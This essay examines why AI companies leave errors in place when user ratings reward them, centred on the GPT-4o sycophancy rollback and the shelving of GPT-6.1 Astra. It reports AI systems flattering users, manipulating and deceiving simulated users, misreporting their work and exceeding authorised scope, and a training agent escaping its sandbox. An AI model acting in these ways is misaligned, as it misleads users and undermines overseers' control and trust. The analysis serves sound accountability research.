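A company that measures its errors well still has to decide which ones are worth paying to fix. When Claude put Thai characters into English answers, customers complained, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to fix the error quickly. The shop's customer, by contrast, was pleased to be told he had 60 days, so if the shop judges its assistant by how customers react on the day, it will count the error as a good answer.

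### How an error comes to look like an improvement

The process usually has four steps:

1. The company measures something quick and cheap, such as thumbs-up ratings, time spent, or the share of users who come back the next day.
2. It releases the version with the best score, or trains the model to produce more of the answers that users rated highly.
3. Some errors raise the score. Praise for a bad idea does, and so does a confident guess where the honest answer was "I don't know".
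4. The version with more of these errors wins, and engineers use it as the baseline for the next comparison.

An AI system can become flattering without anyone intending it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes models that learn to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. The problem is worse when users rate an answer before they find out it is wrong. A customer might give a high rating to an assistant that says a pair of headphones can be returned, only for the shop to refuse them a week later. The customer then complains to the returns desk, which has no connection to the rating.

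Training usually combines several signals, and a small change in their weights can reverse the result. Suppose a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for how much users like it, then takes a weighted average. A candid answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for liking, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on liking, the flattering answer scores higher when

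$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.9(1-w) + 0.5w$$

which means $w$ above 3/7, or about 43%. An engineer who starts at 35% and tests two changes separately, each adding 5 points to the weight, will see the candid answer win both times. With both changes in place the weight is 45%, and training starts to favour flattery.

User reactions work well as quality control for errors that people notice and dislike, such as timeouts and garbled text, but hardly work for errors that people can't detect. If a cited page doesn't support the claim, or a deadline in the answer is a week out of date, most users will never know. A company could stop checking for such errors, save money and see no change in its ratings. Errors that people enjoy are even harder to correct, because fixing them improves the system but worsens the company's user metrics.

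Return visits carry some information about quality, since people abandon a useless tool, but they also increase when people come back for praise. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

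### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the withdrawal and a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, much as two small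 changes together alter the outcome in the example above.

The candidate then went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations (tests on stored prompts) generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In A/B tests, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the product team had several candidates, and that one, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

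The last check was a "vibe check", OpenAI's term for having experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had only a few people's concerns to weigh against the favourable figures, and they decided to release HH.

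The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

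In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it made more specific promises: it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let bad behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an early trial phase, and announce even subtle updates.

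### What the two accounts establish

The most credible parts of OpenAI's account are those that embarrass the company. It had little reason to invent the admissions that it had no release test for sycophancy and that it overruled its own testers. Employees also confirmed to The New York Times that the testers were overruled, and users could see the bad behaviour and the rollback.

The explanation of the cause relies on OpenAI's own statements. In its second account, OpenAI calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI could have tested the effect of the ratings by training the same update with and without that reward, but neither account reports such an ablation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They write that OpenAI's teams found "the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

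The two accounts also describe the ratings differently. The first mentions them as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says the April update introduced an additional reward based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in some other way, but neither account says whether it had. They also don't give the size of the A/B test or the margin by which HH won.

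OpenAI's testers noticed that the model was odd, but the company gave their observations less weight because they didn't come as a number. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, concludes that OpenAI could not measure the signal that the model was odd, which is right only for the automatic tests.

### From the rollback to GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI's rollback removed less of the sycophancy than the company's first account implied. OpenAI wrote that people were now using an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. That version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described at the time as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

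The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one filed in August by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April. He began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the case can't be only about an update that was live for a few days. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. News reports and lawsuits can show that such cases exist, but not how often they happen or whether the same people would have had a crisis anyway.

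In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI then analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. These are percentages of users rather than answers, so they don't measure the model's error rate.

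Many users disliked the safer model and called it cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", an internal alert about what he called the greatest competitive pressure OpenAI had ever faced. Four employees told the reporters that his message said the new version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, OpenAI also said ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and it let customers choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

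Fans of GPT-4o, who had already saved the model once, protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire it on 13 February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users would be 800,000. Either way, a small group valued the model highly, partly for the warmth that critics regarded as its main fault.

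### Experiments on feedback and flattery

Several things changed at once in the GPT-4o case, so it can't show what user ratings do by themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had isolated their effect the year before by training models with reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, one learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't.

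In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving well with everyone else. Such an error would barely change the overall error rate, and the affected users would be among the most satisfied. Real people are less predictable than simulated ones, and the models were small by today's standards, so the experiment shows that the danger exists but not how often it occurs.

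For real people, the best evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first tested 11 models on general requests for advice and found that the models endorsed what a user had done about 50% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every selected post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

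Two experiments with 1,604 people then measured the effects. In the first, participants read about an invented conflict and either a flattering or a critical answer from an AI system. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was set to endorse the user either about as often as commercial models do or less often. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

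| Effect of the flattering system | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the character) were right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the damage | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering system more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less inclined to make peace. These effects held after the researchers controlled for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits, so they weren't limited to an obviously vulnerable group.

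A 9% gain in rated quality would be enough to decide many product tests. Judging by the spread of ratings in the second experiment, an A/B test with about 150 ratings per version would have an 80% chance of detecting it. A company that tests on thousands of people would almost always detect it.

Both experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they eventually came back or apologised. The conflicts were deliberately mild, and Reddit voters' judgement is a debatable standard for who was wrong. The A/B test of HH provides some of the missing evidence from real use, since HH's users did return more often, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

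OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This suggests that time spent is a poor measure of whether a system is good for its users, though it doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

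### The price of caution

Some errors persist because correcting them costs the company more than leaving them alone. This is clearest with abstention, even setting aside the benchmark scoring rules that reward guessing. The retrieval system described earlier answered 11.5% of questions wrongly and could lower this to 5.7% by abstaining on 12.5%. A shop with 200,000 requests a month would have 11,600 fewer wrong answers and 25,000 abstentions.

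Suppose each abstention goes to a member of staff and costs the shop $4. The total is $100,000 a month, or about $8.60 for each wrong answer avoided. If a wrong answer costs the customer $20 on average, abstaining is clearly worthwhile overall. But if only one customer in ten complains, and each complaint costs the shop $40, a wrong answer costs the shop only $4 on average, so it would save money by leaving the errors in place. A rule that made the shop honour whatever its assistant promised would move the cost of the error from the customer to the shop, which can prevent it.

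Extra computation creates a similar conflict. Asking a model the same question twice and abstaining when the answers differ roughly doubles the computing cost. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee pays for this itself, whereas one that charges by the token passes the cost on and has less reason to economise. Customers can also want to save time and computation, which is partly why Anthropic considered a lower reasoning default for Claude Code an acceptable tradeoff. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results from fewer output tokens. When that is true, competition on price doesn't reduce quality. But buyers can see the price more easily than the error rate, which they have to run tests to measure.

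### Leaderboards, launches and incidents

Public leaderboards add a reason to report selectively. On Chatbot Arena, people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 versions are equally good, the top score will be about two standard errors above their true level. Meta also advertised the Arena rank of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the model people could download. The votes record what people like, so a model may rank highly because of flattery as well as accuracy.

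Companies also face pressure to cut testing to meet launch dates. Participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring said that companies monitor less partly because of competitive pressure and cost. A week spent grading outputs delays the release by a week, and nobody can later identify the complaints it prevented.

Companies also have few reasons to share what went wrong. An honest report helps competitors avoid the same fault and may help someone suing the company. The published postmortems about GPT-4o and Claude are therefore valuable, but each followed loud complaints from users. Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Public accounts will over-represent errors that users noticed, which companies already had the most reason to fix.

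Companies sometimes act on errors that no customer would have noticed. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, had found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

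### Customers, courts and regulators

Some customers pay for accuracy and can tell when they aren't getting it. A programmer can see when code doesn't run, and a company can test a model on last year's accounts before buying it. The most detailed complaint about Claude Code in 2026 came from a professional user with months of logs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for business customers, and OpenAI advertised its new model as one that follows directions more closely. This suggests that OpenAI thinks its buyers want such a model, but it is only weak evidence that they are getting one. OpenAI also said that the model's documents "read less like AI", which might make readers less likely to check them.

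Demand from businesses protects users less well when the users aren't the buyers. For example, a shop may pay for a returns assistant that its customers rely on for answers. If the shop looks only at how much staff time the assistant saves, the provider has no commercial reason to reduce the errors that harm those customers.

The fear of losing users can encourage a company to correct an error or discourage it from doing so. In April 2025 it helped end the HH update within days, even though the A/B testers had liked it. One possible explanation is that people compared notes in public and felt differently about the system's praise once they learned that it had also praised the soggy cereal cafe. Six months later, the same fear led to the Code Orange about a safer model. Cheng and colleagues write that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy. This slightly overstates the case, given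 the rollback and GPT-5, but competition seems to discourage flattery mainly when it is blatant.

Liability gives companies a reason to fix errors that ratings miss, because courts consider harm rather than satisfaction. The strength of that incentive depends on the sums involved. Air Canada had to pay its passenger only about 800 Canadian dollars, far less than it would cost to test a chatbot thoroughly. A wrongful-death case is a much larger threat, and OpenAI made several safety changes after Raine's parents sued, including alerts to parents. But it had released GPT-5 in the same month as the suit, so work on that model must have begun earlier. Press coverage was also growing, so it is impossible to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

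Regulation so far does little about errors that people enjoy, such as flattery. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but ordinary flattery probably doesn't meet that definition. The Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems don't normally cover chatbots for everyday conversation. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the models behind major chatbots, to track and report serious incidents, but a flattering answer would rarely count as one.

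### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a choice like the one in April 2025, and this time it held the model back. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission for without checking with the user. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

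Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was also less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less often on hard tasks, which users would have liked. Mint presents the problem as a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. A customer who sees only the finished job may well be pleased with an agent that never stopped to ask. The false reports are worse in this respect, because users rely on them to find out whether anything went wrong.

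The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned release because of errors its customers might not detect, but weaker evidence that it would do so without outside pressure. OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier that its training agent had escaped, and the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for slower development. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a serious problem for the business customers OpenAI wants to win.

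Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the new models, as saying that they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

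One stated reason for shelving GPT-6.1 was poor reporting to the user. The new version was worse on at least one measure of this than GPT-6, the model customers already had. It may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since the quoted comparison is only with GPT-6. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the regression, which buyers would have had trouble finding themselves. But the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 seems to have depended on how bad its errors were and what else it offered, not on a rule against any decline.

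### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Several of the proposed remedies have had some kind of trial, but few have had a controlled one.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward long-term satisfaction | OpenAI promised this in April 2025 but has given no results in its two accounts | Dependence also keeps people satisfied and coming back |
| Filter manipulative answers out of training | Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested it, with mixed results | In some settings, the model learned subtler manipulation |
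| Test for sycophancy before release | Outside testers found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o, though many things had changed | Short tests miss patterns that build up over long conversations |
| Let safety staff block a release | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Managers can set the bar lower for the next version |
| Let users choose a personality | OpenAI has offered this since 2025, without a published trial of its effects | People at risk may choose the most agreeable one |
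| Have outsiders audit the system | The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more prone to simulated unauthorised attacks than older models | An auditor without power over the release can only publish |

As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Dropping user ratings from training altogether would be simpler, but it would lose that information. A company could read those conversations to find errors without using the ratings as a reward, because punishing every answer that gets a thumbs-down would teach the model to avoid unwelcome truths, such as that a customer's return window has closed.

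Companies could test longer-term measures fairly easily, because they already have records of old A/B tests. A shop could take 20 past comparisons between versions of its AI assistant and check whether the version with better ratings that week also led to fewer disputed returns two months later. If the two measures nearly always favor the same version, ratings are good enough for most decisions. If they often disagree, the shop has probably been choosing versions that please customers at first but disappoint them later. Disputes are rare, so small tests would often be inconclusive, and the shop would learn most from its largest ones.
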